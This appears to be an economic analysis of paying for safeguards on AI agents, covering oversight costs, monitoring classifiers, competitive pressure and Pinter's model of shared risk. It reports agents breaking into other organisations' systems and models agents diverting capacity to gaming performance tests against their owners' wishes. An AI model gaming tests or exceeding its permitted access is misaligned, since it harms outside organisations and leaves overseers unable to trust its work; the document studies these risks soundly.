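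Official cost estimates are old and cover high-risk AI in general, not agents. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at about €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification, together 5–9% of the system's price. The Commission expected human oversight to cost the organisation using the system another €5,000–8,000 a year. At €50 an hour, that pays for at most 160 hours, whereas careful review of 1,000 agent calls a month, at five minutes each, takes 1,000 hours a year.

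A legal duty to have a person in charge can also increase harm if it displaces a more effective safeguard. If a rule made the company with a million calls replace its classifier with quick approval by a person, the company would pay about $137,000 more a month and prevent about $151,000 less harm, based on the catch rates in Anthropic's test.

The person overseeing an AI system may end up with the blame when it fails. Htin gives the example of the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls someone in this position a "liability sponge". If a company can shift blame onto a reviewer who had little chance of catching the error, it has less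 reason to pay for a safeguard that would catch it.

### Who pays now

OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen to absorb some of the computing cost. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company regards its expanded monitoring as an internal research cost and won't charge customers for it, according to The Next Web. OpenAI doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so its investors bear much of this cost for now. Customers could still pay later through higher prices rather than a separate monitoring charge.

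Anthropic's individual and team subscribers no longer pay separately for auto mode's classifier, but they may still pay for it indirectly through the price of their plans.

More companies will use the classifier if they aren't charged for its checks. In the example with a million calls, checking them costs $2,000 a month and false alarms cost $200. If the checks are free to the company, the classifier pays for itself once the expected loss exceeds about $225 a month, instead of $2,500. A company that expects to lose $1,000 a month would now switch it on and prevent $890 of that loss. But if the checks still use $2,000 worth of computing, society is worse off unless the classifier also saves outsiders at least $1,310 a month. Free safeguards therefore make the most sense where agents can harm people other than their users.

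### Does competition punish the careful company?

A company that pays for safeguards has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and may release its products later. If customers can't see the difference in safety, they will tend to choose the cheaper or newer product. Catalini and colleagues predict that using unverified agents will become the rational choice for individual companies, because each keeps the gains while everyone shares the risk. They want liability rules that stop reckless companies from outcompeting careful ones.

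Companies can get stuck this way without safeguards even when the harm falls on each other. Suppose the company in the $50,000 example has one rival facing the same choice, and each company's safeguard saves outsiders $100,000, including $30,000 for the other company. The table shows the first company's yearly gain or loss, compared with neither company buying the safeguard.

| | Rival buys | Rival doesn't buy |
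|---|---|---|
| Company buys | +$10,000 | −$20,000 |
| Company doesn't buy | +$30,000 | $0 |

The company is $20,000 better off without the safeguard, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so neither buys it. If both bought it, each would be $10,000 better off than if neither did, and everyone else would save $140,000.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits this argument. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that pauses alone bears the full cost of the delay, while its rivals can keep creating the same risk.

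Events that summer fit the argument less well. OpenAI paused some of its training in July and August, even though Anthropic argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training. Competition evidently doesn't rule out every costly precaution. But both companies acted after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, when the risk to their reputations was unusually high. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that market pressure would partly determine how long OpenAI's effort lasted.

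One reply to the argument is that many safeguards are cheap. In Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and it interrupts programmers less, so a company could want it without caring about outsiders. This reply is convincing for classifiers and backups, but much less so for a pause that costs millions.

Customers may also demand safety. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. In the $50,000 example, the company's customers could pay enough extra to cover the gap if they knew they would receive at least $20,000 of the benefit to outsiders. But customers mainly pay to protect themselves. The harm to Hugging Face and Medicare came from OpenAI's internal testing and research, so customers who wanted safer products had little reason to pay to prevent it.

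Companies could also agree to act together. The leading developers have signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. In the two-company example, both would benefit from agreeing to buy the safeguard, but either could gain another $20,000 by secretly breaking the agreement. The agreement would therefore need inspections or penalties, which is one reason to involve governments.

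### An economic model of shared risk

The more companies share a risk, the less incentive each has to pay for safeguards. Suppose 1,000 companies share a loss equally, and one of them could buy a $10,000 safeguard that would reduce the total expected loss by $100,000. That company's own expected loss would fall by only $100. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies this problem in a model of a whole economy.

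In the model, each company buys computing capacity and hands it to an AI agent. The agent does useful work with some of it and diverts the rest to something the owner doesn't want, such as gaming a performance test. It values both the company's profit and its score on the unwanted task. Diversion also adds to the risk of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. If *X* is the total capacity that agents divert and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is, the probability of that loss is:

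1 − *e*^(−ξ*X*)

Each company treats this probability as fixed, because its own agent barely affects it. The company therefore ignores the risk that its agent adds for everyone else, and buys too much capacity. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, each company installs 1 unit, but 0.86 units would be best for people overall.

Pinter then lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't do what the company needs. More verification doesn't always make people better off. If every company verifies more, agents do more useful work, and the companies want more employees to work alongside them. Wages rise because the number of workers is fixed. This makes useful AI work less profitable, which partly restores the agents' incentive to divert capacity, so each company gains less than it expected when it paid for the verification.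 Without a common risk, people would be better off if all companies cut verification slightly. When there is a common risk, extra verification also makes the common loss less likely, so it can leave people better or worse off overall.

A small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification raises welfare in the model. In Pinter's example, each company starts with about 1.196 units of capacity, and its agent diverts 0.443 of them. Each company gives up about 0.005 units to pay for slightly more verification, which keeps useful work the same, so the whole cut comes out of diverted capacity. The common loss then becomes less likely, which makes useful work a little more attractive to the agents, and output rises slightly. Total spending stays essentially the same.

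This result depends on several assumptions:

- The companies are identical and too small to influence wages or the common risk, and the supply of labour is fixed.
- Owners know what their agents want but can't directly control how they use the capacity.
- The common loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores on the unwanted task.
- Verification makes agents care less about those scores, and each further increase costs more than the last.
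- Companies start from the mix of capacity and verification that is most profitable for them, and their agents already divert some capacity.
- A rise in the common risk leads to more diversion, but not so much that the two drive each other out of control.

The wage effect matters only when many companies change their verification at once, so it gives a single company no reason to verify less. A larger weakness is that the main model treats all diversion as equally dangerous. In the model, an hour spent gaming a test adds as much risk as an hour spent breaking into another company, although verification may be much better at preventing one than the other.

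Pinter had no data on the size of these effects, so he asked AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI about an imaginary group of 10,000 software companies. Their 12 central sets of answers imply that agents divert 1–7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1–1.3%. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which put that chance at about 68% and 83%. All these figures are opinions. The 12 sets aren't independent evidence either, because each model produced three of them and different models tend to share errors.

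The verification result doesn't depend on the AI models' answers, but its practical importance depends on how much capacity agents divert. In Pinter's verification example, agents divert 37%, several times the share in any of the models' central answers. If the true share is closer to those answers, the gain from shifting spending is probably smaller.

Companies wouldn't shift from capacity to verification on their own, because each has already chosen the mix that suits it best. A subsidy for verification might not cause the shift either, since companies could verify more without cutting capacity. A charge on capacity can backfire. In an example with two industries, Pinter finds that a small charge on one industry makes people better off, while a small charge on the other makes them worse off.
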